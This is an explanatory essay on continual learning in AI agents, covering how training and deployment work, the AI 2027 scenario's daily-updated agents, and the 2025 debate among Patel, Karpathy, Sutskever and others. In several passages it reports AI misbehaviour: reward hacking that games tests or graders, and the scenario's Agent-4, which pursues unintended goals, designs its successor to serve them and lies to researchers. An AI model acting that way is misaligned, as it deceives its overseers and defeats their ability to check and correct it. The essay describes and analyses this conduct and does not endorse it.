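# Agents that never finish training: AI 2027's premise and the continual-learning debate

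## What does it mean for a model to finish training?

Continual learning is learning that carries on after an AI system is deployed. Most AI models in everyday use do very little of it. A company trains a model, stops, and then deploys a copy whose internal numbers stay the same for as long as it is in use. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined an AI agent whose training never stops. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on its own, with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In the same year, several prominent people argued that existing models could not keep learning, and that this was the main obstacle to human-level AI. Knowing what training does to a model, and what happens when it ends, helps in judging whether the two groups meant the same ability.

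### How training sets the weights

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network. The network uses a long chain of multiplications and additions to turn text into a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The weights are the numbers in the network that training adjusts, and they determine how the model behaves. Models have billions of weights, and the largest have a trillion or more.

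Pretraining comes first, and its raw material is an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The training program gives the network the beginning of a passage and measures how badly it predicts what follows. After "Pleased to meet", to borrow an example from *AI 2027*, the right continuation is "you". The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right word. If "you" got a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; if it got 0.9, the loss is 0.11. For every weight, the program then works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

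new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

After training on trillions of words, the network has learned many facts and a lot about grammar and style, because all of this helps it predict text.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Some of it uses the same procedure on more carefully chosen text, such as instructions paired with good responses. The rest is mostly reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts the model based on scores for its attempts. For example, the task might be to write a function that passes a set of tests. The model writes sixteen versions, the training program runs the tests, and four versions pass. The program then shifts the weights so that the choices in those four become more likely and the choices in the other twelve less likely. Engineers call the attempts on-policy data if they come from the version of the model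 that the program is updating. Much of RL's appeal is that nobody has to supply an example answer, but a model can also earn a high score in ways its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a function that merely recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs also gets full marks.

Post-training shapes tendencies as well as skills. An agent that makes sure it understands its task before starting succeeds more often, so training strengthens that habit. *AI 2027* calls such habits "drives", in quotation marks, and concedes that nobody can simply look inside a network and check for them.

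Nothing in the update rule marks an end point. Training stops because a company stops it, usually because the budget has run out, the gains have become small, or a release date has arrived. Engineers then save a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights at that moment, which they can load a month later to continue training as before. A "finished" model is therefore a copy that the company has decided not to train further.

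### From checkpoint to customer

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) divides the usual life of a model into four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Its running example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. The developers train CodeBot on code written up to some cutoff date, then freeze its weights. Evaluators test it, and customers use it for months while the developers collect feedback, train and test a second version, and replace the first. Each version stops learning before customers start using it.

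The tests in the middle, called pre-deployment evaluations, cover what a model can do and how it tends to behave. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including lying and flattery. Deployment means putting the model to work, either for customers (external deployment) or for the company's own staff (internal deployment). A model can work internally for months without any outsider seeing it.

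According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model identifier, the name a customer's software uses to request a model, refers to one snapshot, and the company does not change the weights behind it. An updated version gets a new identifier. Behaviour may still shift slightly when the software around the model changes, such as the safety filters or the code that picks each word from the model's probabilities. Some of Anthropic's older models also have a short alias that points to the most recent snapshot, so a customer who uses the alias could receive different weights under the same name.

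A model's replacement is just as discrete. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, an old model gets a retirement date, after which requests to it fail. The company urges customers to test their applications on the successor well before then, which is sensible because the successor is a different set of weights and may do the same job differently.

The drawback of finishing training is that a model's knowledge stops at a certain date. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned from public information up to July 2025, and its knowledge is most reliable up to January of that year. Later information has to come from somewhere other than training. If CodeBot's training ended in January, it won't have learned about a software library released in March. It can also repeat a mistake that a user has already corrected many times.

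Companies have reasons to accept that a deployed model doesn't learn from its users. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that praising a model during a chat doesn't change its weights, and argues that this is for the best for now. If every piece of feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist.

Even within this cycle, the word "finished" was already imprecise. When OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, finishes training its model Agent-1, the scenario calls the phrase a bit of a misnomer, because the company keeps releasing versions with extra training. Kokotajlo and colleagues give examples in a footnote. Agent-1 is weaker in obscure programming languages than in Python, so OpenBrain generates practice material in those languages. It also fits poorly into office routines, so OpenBrain builds a course to train it to use Slack, the workplace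 messaging service. Real companies update their models in much the same way. Such an update still separates an old version from a new one, and the company can run its tests in between.

### What lasts from one session to the next

A deployed model's reply depends on its weights and the text in its context window, apart from some deliberate randomness in the choice of words. The context window holds the conversation so far, along with any documents or instructions that came with it. The weights are the same for everyone, so anything particular to one user is in the context window. When the session ends, that text is gone, and the next session starts with the same weights and an empty window. Calling this "forgetting" is slightly misleading, because the session never changed the weights.

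Within a session, though, a model can adapt a good deal. A model shown three invoices in a firm's house style will probably write the fourth the same way. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could take in up to a million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), enough for several long books. The adaptation lasts as long as the text stays in the model's context window.

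The obvious remedy is to save some of the text. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begins each session with a fresh context window, but Anthropic describes two ways it carries knowledge between sessions. The user writes a file of standing instructions, and the model writes notes for itself based on the user's corrections and preferences. Claude Code loads both at the start of every session. Like any other text in the window, they influence what the model does but don't force it to comply, so a user who needs to rule out an action altogether has to block it another way.

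Changes to notes are also easier to undo than changes to weights. Someone can delete a stored document that turns out to be harmful, but, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes, nobody knows a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

### Continual learning and its neighbours

Definitions differ on whether an agent that keeps notes is learning continually. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses "continual learning" only for changes to the weights and explicitly excludes memory features. Subramani, Arike and colleagues use a wider definition in their 2026 LessWrong series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, which counts any agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment. The updates can be to the weights, the context window, a bank of stored memories, the tools, or the scaffold, which is the ordinary program that calls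 the model and decides what to do with its output. The wider definition is better for comparing agents, because a lesson that an agent keeps and uses next month matters to its user wherever it is stored.

It does make the bar very low. A coding agent that has saved one line about a preference for tabs over spaces is over it. Subramani and colleagues treat this criterion as more or less a yes-or-no matter and put the real demands into three further marks, each of which an agent can meet to a greater or lesser degree. An effective continual learner

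- undergoes persistent updates constantly;
- learns useful new knowledge and abilities efficiently from those updates;
- does not lose its existing abilities in the process (losing them is catastrophic forgetting, a well-known hazard of training a network on new data).

The tab-and-space agent does poorly on the second mark, and perhaps on the first. Under this scheme, the note files of today's coding agents are early forms of continual learning. In-context learning over a very long session also counts, but it is weaker than a change to the weights that lasts indefinitely. Subramani and colleagues still rate current models as very weak continual learners overall.

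"Online learning" sounds like continual learning but has an older, narrower meaning. In textbooks it refers to an algorithm that updates on each example as it arrives, instead of collecting a large batch first. A spam filter that adjusts its weights every time a user marks a message as junk is an online learner. Online learning does not require deployment, since a laboratory can run an online algorithm through a stored dataset, one example at a time, and then freeze the result for good. An agent with frozen weights and a growing file of notes is a continual learner but does no online learning in the textbook sense.

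When people say that an AI "keeps learning", they tend to mean one of two things. *Repeated retraining* means replacing a model's weights, at short intervals, with a version trained on a new batch of data. The four-step cycle already does this slowly, and *AI 2027* shortens the interval to a day. *On-the-job learning* means getting better at a particular job from a few experiences of it. For example, a new employee who is told once that invoices over a certain sum need a second signature gets one from then on. This kind of learning depends heavily on sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves per example or attempt.

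Either can occur without the other. A company might retrain a model every night on a million programming exercises, and the model would keep getting better at programming without ever learning the rule about signatures. An agent whose weights never change might write the rule down after one correction and follow it for years. Subramani and colleagues judge that on-the-job learning, where an agent reflects on a handful of experiences and draws a reusable general lesson from them, is weak or missing in current agents.

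### The scenario

*AI 2027*, published on April 3, 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a month-by-month story of how AI might come to exceed human ability. Its authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Their stated aim was predictive accuracy, and they wanted claims concrete enough for others to check years later. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for whichever company leads the field, to avoid singling out a real one. Its Agent-1 model, under development in late 2025, is particularly good at helping with AI research. Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and Agent-3, which outdoes the best human programmers, in March. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is a better AI researcher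 than any human but has different goals from the ones OpenBrain intended. Agent-4 starts designing Agent-5 to serve its own goals. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which OpenBrain slows down.

When *AI 2027* was published, 2027 was the year its authors thought most likely for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which made it their mode. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI even odds of arriving, were later because much of the probability was spread over a long run of later years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts the April 2025 medians at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the story's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that the median had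 moved later by publication. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander said they kept the date because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would have been annoying.

The medians kept moving later, reaching December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland by January 2026. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still put real progress at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. The forecasts then moved earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was already speeding up AI development by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. They now expect an AI researcher roughly comparable to Agent-4 to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

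## What does AI 2027 say about agents whose training never ends?

*AI 2027* devotes one paragraph to the idea that an agent's training might never end. The paragraph is in the January 2027 chapter, "Agent-2 Never Finishes Learning". Most of the detail is in later chapters, footnotes and supplements.

### From occasional patches to daily updates

OpenBrain is already patching Agent-1 after it has nominally finished training, and the improvements accumulate. In early 2026 Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster than it would be without AI. By January 2027 the latest Agent-1 could double the pace. Algorithmic progress means better training methods, which produce a more capable model from the same computing power. A patch seems to start when somebody at OpenBrain notices a weakness and decides it is worth fixing.

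Agent-2 gets new weights every day, whether or not anybody has noticed a weakness. Each version trains on additional data that the previous version generated the day before. The scenario calls this "effectively" online learning, and the qualifier is needed because Agent-2 learns from a whole day's data at a time.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario by one of its five authors, gives a training period for each agent. There are breaks of about a month between Agent-0 and Agent-1 and between Agent-1 and Agent-2, but none after that. Agent-2 trains from April 2026 to March 2027, Agent-3 from March to August, and Agent-4 from August to December. Agent-2's training ends, after about three months of daily updates, only because Agent-3 takes over. Dean also expects no large pretraining runs in 2027, with nearly all of that year's training being further post-training of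 the big model that the company trained in 2026. If so, the names Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 mostly mark stages in the training of one model.

### One turn of the loop

The scenario never sets out the daily cycle in one place, but the January and March chapters contain the pieces:

1. *Generate.* Copies of the current version produce training data, including attempts at a huge number of tasks. In March this keeps three huge data centres busy day and night.
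2. *Score and filter.* OpenBrain has the results evaluated and throws out the poor ones. One method is rejection sampling, in which a model writes many answers and only those that pass a check go into the training data. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 are real models whose developers used it.
3. *Update.* Two more data centres use what is left to adjust the weights.
4. *Replace.* The working copies switch to the new weights, and the next day's data comes from the improved version.

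Frequently generating new training data with the updated model is useful because RL works best with on-policy attempts, meaning those made by the version being trained. Attempts from a three-month-old version are full of mistakes that the current one no longer makes. In AI 2027, Agent-2 trains on data from a version that is at most a day or so old.

### Practice or real work?

In January, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on the best of the huge amounts of synthetic data it generates and on recordings of paid workers solving long tasks. The recordings cost about $4 billion a year (the equivalent of 20,000 full-time workers, at 2,000 hours each and $100 an hour). OpenBrain also trains Agent-2 almost continuously with RL on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks.

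The exercises get closer to real research in March, when Agent-3 has taken over the coding and OpenBrain can build new exercises quickly. In an older exercise, the agent might get some GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) and instructions for an experiment, and be graded on its engineering. In a newer one, a thousand copies get a few hundred GPUs, an internet connection and some research challenges, and have to make progress together, with higher scores for more impressive results.

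None of this says that the work Agent-2 does for OpenBrain's researchers goes back into its training. The phrase about data from the previous version could cover such work, but the March chapter has whole data centres of copies producing synthetic data, and mentions the "thousands" of copies that work as researchers separately. Dean also separates the two in a projection of how the leading company divides its computing power:

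| Use of computing power | 2024 | Jan–Mar 2027 | Oct–Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AIs that do research | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Dean describes these figures as a best guess. They don't quite match the March chapter, where generating data gets three data centres and training gets two, though the difference may come from how RL attempts are counted. By these figures, the copies that generate data in early 2027 use more than four times as much computing power as the copies that do research. Even if all the real research went into the training data, it would probably make up less than a fifth of the total.

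AI 2027 therefore supports the description "trained on its own output" better than "trained on its own job". The difference is fairly small for OpenBrain, because its job is AI research and so are many of the exercises. It would be larger for a firm whose agent has to learn the firm's own rules, such as one about second signatures on invoices.

One of the March breakthroughs gives Agent-3 a long-term memory that could hold a lesson of that sort. It stores lists of numbers instead of written notes. Some of its memory banks serve a single task, while others are shared by all the agents that work for one person, for one company or in one type of job. A correction to one agent could then reach others that share its memory bank without any change to the weights. The scenario covers this only briefly, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) still treats it as an open question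 whether current methods lack online or continual learning.

### How a model can learn from its own output

A model trained to imitate its own typical answers would learn almost nothing, because it already gives those answers. OpenBrain gets past this problem with iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which starts to produce results on a large scale in March.

Take a model M₀. *Amplification* means spending much more computation on a task than usual. The model can think for longer, use tools or consult other copies, and an equally thorough evaluation picks out the best results. Call this whole expensive arrangement Amp(M₀). *Distillation* means training a new model, M₁, to reach the same results quickly and cheaply. Then the process starts again from M₁:

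M₀ → Amp(M₀) → M₁ → Amp(M₁) → M₂ → …

Suppose M₀ solves one kind of programming problem in 20 per cent of its attempts. If it makes sixteen independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97 per cent, and a set of tests can identify the right one. Training on the right answers might then raise the success rate of a single attempt to 60 per cent. On harder problems, which M₀ solves once in a hundred attempts, sixteen attempts produce at least one right answer about 15 per cent of the time, which is enough to start learning from.

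AI 2027 uses AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as its precedent. In its amplification step, AlphaGo searched through many possible continuations of the game and played against itself. RL then trained the results into the network. A stronger network made the next search better, and the program eventually surpassed the best human players. In the same way, OpenBrain keeps training Agent-3 to do in a single step what used to take it a lot of thinking, so the next round of long thinking starts from a higher level.

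The loop's weak point is the check. Suppose the check passes every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten. On the easier problems above, 29 per cent of the answers that pass would be wrong. On the harder ones, 91 per cent would be wrong, and M₁ would mostly be learning to produce wrong answers that pass the check. The further the loop pushes a model beyond what it can already do, the more accurate the check has to be.

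Early versions of IDA had worked for years in mathematics and programming, where exact checks are often available. By March 2027 in the scenario, models have also become good enough at judging subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, for the method to help with many other tasks. The loop's value outside mathematics and programming depends on this big assumption. Even in the scenario, research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running, is still hard to train because feedback is slow and data is scarce. Agent-3 also ends up honest only about things that the training process can verify.

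### From Agent-3 to Agent-4

By June, Agent-3 has made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress ten times faster, or about a year's worth every month. The supply of chips is growing only at its normal rate, so computing power now limits the company's progress. OpenBrain therefore gives Agent-3 near-continuous additional RL instead of starting new giant training runs. Another reason to avoid long runs is that, at this pace, one lasting six months would end with methods six years behind the company's latest.

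Agent-4, which arrives in September, begins as a copy of Agent-3. It then goes through an enormous online training regime that combines alignment training, meant to give it the right goals, with training in new skills, which gets most of the effort. Whole virtual companies of Agent-4 copies practise long, difficult tasks. Most of the tasks are simulated, but some are real AI research, which is the scenario's clearest statement that real work goes into the training. Copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 grade both the results and the behaviour, so Agent-4 is trained partly on its own grades. Its goals already differ somewhat from the ones OpenBrain intended, and they move further away as the training continues.

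The scenario isn't entirely consistent about where Agent-4 comes from. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain tried a new architecture at a small scale and then scaled it up, and training it takes a large part of the main computing cluster about three weeks. That sounds more like a new model than a copy of Agent-3. Three weeks is also hard to reconcile with the August-to-December training period in Dean's table. Perhaps OpenBrain carries over as much of Agent-3 as the new design allows and then keeps training the result, but this isn't clear from the text.

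In the race ending, Agent-4 works out how its own network functions, untangles it and rewrites much of it as readable code. This process, rather than more of the same training, produces Agent-5.

### Would a new model every three months do?

Much of the plot would still work if OpenBrain instead froze its best model, used it for three months and then replaced it. The leak to the *New York Times* and the oversight committee's 6–4 vote depend on a model that frightens people and a rival close behind, not on how often the weights change. Agent-4 could also turn out just as dishonest, because its dishonesty comes from a scoring process that mostly can't distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest. Three months of training followed by a freeze would reward the same behaviour.

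Continued training is also a lesser reason for Agent-2's secrecy. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house mainly because it is dangerous and because the company wants to use it for its own research. But AI 2027 adds in a footnote that further post-training is still bringing large gains, so there is no particular reason to release a product yet. If the gains continue, this reasoning could delay release indefinitely, along with the testing that outsiders normally do at that point.

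The premise mainly affects speed, and its effect grows over the year. In the scenario, AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 3 in January, 4 in March, 10 in June and 50 in September. If the multiplier rises smoothly between those dates and the rise comes entirely from better versions of the model, a company that kept using its January version until March would make about 86 per cent of OpenBrain's progress in those months. With the March version, it would make 61 per cent of OpenBrain's progress up to June, and with the June version 40 per cent up to September. The real loss would be smaller if some of the rise came from better tools or organisation, but larger because slow progress in one period means a weaker model in the next. Either way, quarterly releases would cause little delay in the winter but would probably push the events of the autumn well into 2028.

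AI 2027 says little about how constant updates affect safety tests. The safety team spends months testing Agent-3 while OpenBrain is still training it, and neither ending depends on a test result that an update had made outdated. In the slowdown ending, the frequent versions even help. Researchers take frozen copies of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, isolate them, and ask each the same questions about its research. The copies tell contradictory lies, which helps persuade OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. The method might well work with fewer versions, since it depends heavily on keeping the copies apart.

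Daily updating at first helps the Chinese agents who steal Agent-2 in February. They start a routine update, or wait for one, and copy the checkpoint in pieces, about 4 per cent from each of 25 servers. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. After the theft, OpenBrain still can't close all the fast connections between its data centres, because those training the model have to exchange weights quickly.

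The theft gives DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, a single day's version of OpenBrain's model, which is out of date by the next day. If OpenBrain instead released a model every three months, a stolen copy could match its best for weeks. DeepCent's copy improves only if DeepCent trains it further, which takes data, graders and many chips. DeepCent does this with about half as much computing power as OpenBrain has. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) puts China about six months behind until the theft. By August the gap has narrowed to two months, partly because a spy was still passing on OpenBrain's research secrets. DeepCent's AIs now speed up its research tenfold, compared with twenty-five-fold at OpenBrain, and the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink.

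## Why was continual learning called the missing capability in 2025?

*AI 2027* describes daily updates that make an AI better at AI research, but says little about ordinary office work. Two months after it appeared, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote about trying to use language models in his own office. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argued that a model can't get better at a job the way an employee does, and that this would hold AI back for years. The idea caught on, and according to a later post, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, researchers often name continual learning first when asked what AGI still needs. Researchers didn't all mean the same thing by the term, and some thought the main missing capability was something else.

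### Patel's argument

Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast out of language models. He wanted them to turn automatic transcripts into readable text, pick out clips worth posting and help him write essays. Such tasks are short and consist entirely of text, so they ought to suit a language model. He rated the results five out of ten, which might be a respectable start for a new employee. But the tools stayed at five, while his human editors had become extremely good. His argument has four steps:

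1. Workers are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Models can't do this. Users are stuck with the abilities a model arrives with, and have no way to give it general feedback that lasts.
3. Better instructions don't solve the problem, because notes do not replace practice.
4. Most white-collar jobs therefore stay out of reach until models can learn at work, even if models can do many of the separate tasks.

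So Patel's "continual learning" is on-the-job learning, not repeated retraining.

Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment would have gone away. He disagreed with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who had said on the podcast that such work would probably be automated within five years even if progress stalled completely, because data on each kind of task is easy to collect. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was inclined to take the other side of that bet, and Kokotajlo gave even odds of it happening by the end of 2028.

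Patel based the 2032 date on little evidence. He saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to existing models, but the first GPT model had come out only seven years earlier, and he thought another seven years was long enough for somebody to find a way. He also said his probabilities were spread very widely.

The same argument led Patel to expect enormous changes in the longer term. Copies of a model could merge what they learn, which human employees can't do. If thousands of copies learned thousands of different jobs and pooled the results, the model might in effect become superintelligent without further improvements in algorithms. He didn't expect this to come as a surprise, because competition would push companies to release a broken early version first.

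### What makes an employee useful

Mowshowitz doubts that AI has to fit into a job designed for a person. Even if models stopped improving, he argues, companies would gradually rearrange work around what models do well. Patel thinks large firms would already be doing this if the models were good enough. In a second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called it "cope" to blame slow adoption on the time any new technology takes to spread.

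Mowshowitz also points out how much people invest in a human employee. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency, which he puts at four more years. In many other jobs, a new employee costs more than they bring in for years. By comparison, a hundred hours of work on a few podcast tools is very little. This is a fair point about effort, but it doesn't fully address Patel's argument. A human employee learns a good deal by doing the work, whereas most of Patel's hundred hours went into instructions that left the model unchanged.

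Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz reprints, questioned the contrast between raw intelligence and learning. People usually count how quickly someone learns a job as part of intelligence. In humans, this ability correlates with the quick problem-solving that IQ tests measure, but models are relatively worse at learning a job. If the two abilities are also linked in models, general progress might improve on-the-job learning without anyone working on it separately.

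### Learning from practice

RL lets a model learn through practice, but Patel thought it was too clumsy for continual learning. His editors had improved by noticing many small things and thinking hard about what the audience liked, without anyone building a scored exercise for each part of their job. A smarter model might turn a general comment from its boss into practice problems and train on those, but Patel thought this would be really hard to get working across different kinds of tasks.

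Greenblatt thought the gap was only one of degree. In his view, people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and then changing their behaviour a lot on the strength of one case. A company could use RL on a model in much the same way. It would work less well than it does for people because models are worse at two things:

- *Self-checking.* The model has to judge its own work correctly, and go on doing so while training rewards it for getting a good judgement.
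- *Sample efficiency.* This matters most when feedback is rare.

Both were improving. Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning (a short round of further training on examples) and a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for the podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product.

Self-checking is difficult, as an example from Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, shows. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), he described a training run in which one model graded another's solutions to maths problems. The scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the grader rated as certainly correct. Engineers can train the grader to give this string a zero, but the new grader will have other weak spots. Karpathy guessed that such a grader might work for 10 or 20 steps of training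 but not for 100 or 1,000. An agent that learned from its own judgements throughout six months in a job would need a far more reliable grader.

Karpathy also explained why RL gets so little out of each attempt. A model may work on a problem for a minute and receive a single number at the end. If the answer is right, training makes every step along the way more likely, including the wrong turns. A person would review the solution and work out which parts had helped, so Karpathy doubts that people use RL much for intellectual tasks. He and Greenblatt agree that models learn too little from each attempt, but disagree about the fix. Steady improvements to RL should close the gap if human review is just a more efficient kind of RL, but if it is a different process, somebody has to invent an equivalent for models. Karpathy expected AI to need perhaps three to five more major changes to its algorithms.

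Karpathy saw continual learning as one of several capabilities that agents lacked in 2025. He said they also lacked intelligence, handled images and sound poorly and couldn't use a computer well. He thought it would take about a decade to fix these problems, and that no one would hire an agent as they would an intern until then. He called this estimate an intuition, based on some 15 years of watching predictions in the field succeed and fail.

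Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thought there was a deeper problem. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, meaning that what they learn in one situation helps them less in another. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. He said models resemble the first student, but with even more practice. He thought this might explain why a model could score highly on difficult tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first.

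People also need far less practice. Sutskever noted that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 human games, which at ten minutes each would be over 18 years of continuous play. Evolution may explain part of the difference, since the teenager starts with excellent vision. But people also learn algebra and programming well, and these are much too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone specifically for them. Sutskever concluded that humans probably have a better general method of learning. He said he had ideas about what it was but could not discuss them, so others can't yet check them.

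Sutskever agreed with Patel that continual learning was important. He argued that a human being would not qualify as an AGI by the usual definition, because any one person lacks most human knowledge and has to learn as they go. He therefore imagined a superintelligence as something like a very able and eager 15-year-old who learns to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error after deployment.

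If Sutskever is right about generalisation, though, agents' lack of continual learning is partly a symptom of how poorly they generalise. An agent that generalised badly might update its weights every hour, memorise last week's invoices and still not know what to do with an unusual one today. If it could draw the right lesson from a single correction, it would mainly need somewhere to store that lesson. This is the best reason to think that sample efficiency and generalisation matter more than whether the weights keep changing.

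Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected the largest training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. If an AI matched the best humans' sample efficiency (how much they learn per example) and used as little computation as a brain, one training run might produce something vastly superhuman. If human-like learning needed much more computation, the jump that Patel expected would be slower. Greenblatt thought developers would probably automate AI research before matching the best humans' sample efficiency. They could compensate with huge numbers of exercises, and every copy of the AI could use each lesson once it was learned.

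### Notes in place of practice

Patel compared teaching a model with fixed weights to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A child normally learns the instrument by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. In Patel's version, a student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. When he fails too, the teacher improves the notes for a third student. Patel thought no child would ever learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Users have to teach the model like this because it starts each session without what it learned in earlier ones.

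The saxophone is a slightly unfair example, since playing it takes physical skill that is hard to describe. Much of what an office worker needs to know, such as which invoices require a second signature, is easy to write down. Patel's examples from his own work are more convincing. When he wrote essays with a model, its first paragraphs were bad and he rewrote them. After about four, it had picked up his style and began to make good suggestions, but it had lost that style by the next session. He had a similar problem with Claude Code, which replaces a long session with a summary when the context window fills up. It sometimes undid a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

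Mowshowitz thought that a determined user could fix both problems. Patel could start each session with a collection of his earlier corrections, and a comment in the code could explain why the improvement was there. The saxophone teacher also has advantages that Patel left out. The notes can be as long as several books, the student can build tools, and the teacher can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as many times as she likes. Mowshowitz guessed that about ten such tricks might be enough together, although he didn't claim to have a working solution. A reader commenting on his later post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* made the more general point that a system can learn continually even if the language model inside it does not.

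Another possibility is to train models to take better notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes having a model write notes, scoring it on later tasks done with those notes, and penalising long notes. Some of the tasks would be unrelated to the notes, so that the model also learned when to ignore them. The author had not tried this, and warned that the notes might become too dense for people to read. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) says that by July 2026 the field mostly treated continual learning as a problem of managing the context window. That is closer to Mowshowitz's approach than to Patel's.

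Notes have one clear advantage over weights, which is that a model retains more detail from text in its context window than from text it was trained on. Patel put a calculation to Karpathy that compares how much a model stores per token in each case. Meta's Llama 3 has a version with 70 billion weights that was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it stores about 0.07 bits in its weights per training token. When the same model reads a token in its context window, it stores about 320 kilobytes of temporary working data, or 35 million times as much. Most of that data probably isn't useful knowledge, so the ratio shouldn't be taken too literally. But it fits Karpathy's experience that a model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its context window. He compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context window to working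 memory.

Karpathy says models lack a way to move what they encounter during the day into their weights, as people seem to do when they sleep. He imagines a model that reviews the day's events at length, writes practice material about them and trains on it, perhaps changing only a small set of extra weights for each user. One difficulty is that what a model writes about a text varies very little from one attempt to the next. Karpathy says ChatGPT, for example, has only about three jokes. A model that trains for too long on such material gets worse.

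Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, makes the most ambitious argument against notes, claiming that for really new ideas, nothing in the context window can replace a change to the weights. In the discussion of his LessWrong post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he asks readers to imagine a language model whose training data contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, but whose context window contains several textbooks on it. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't cover or develop the subject further.

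His reason is that a language model produces each new token by processing everything in the window through a fixed sequence of layers, and information can't travel from a later layer back to an earlier one. The concepts of linear algebra build on each other. Eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. Byrnes thinks there are too few layers to build all of this up from nothing. The weights don't change between tokens, so the model processes the textbooks each time as if for the first time, and any notes it has written are just more pages that it can't understand. A human student would also find the first page baffling, but after some weeks her brain would have changed and she could read it.

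One commenter replied that writing does carry information back to the first layer. If a model worked out a good explanation of matrices and wrote it down, the early layers could take it in quickly the next time, and the stored working data would serve much the same purpose as new weights. The commenter added that RL might teach a model to write explanations that suited it particularly well. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations. The commenter accepted that existing models were bad at this kind of learning, but thought it plausible that bigger models with more training would manage it.

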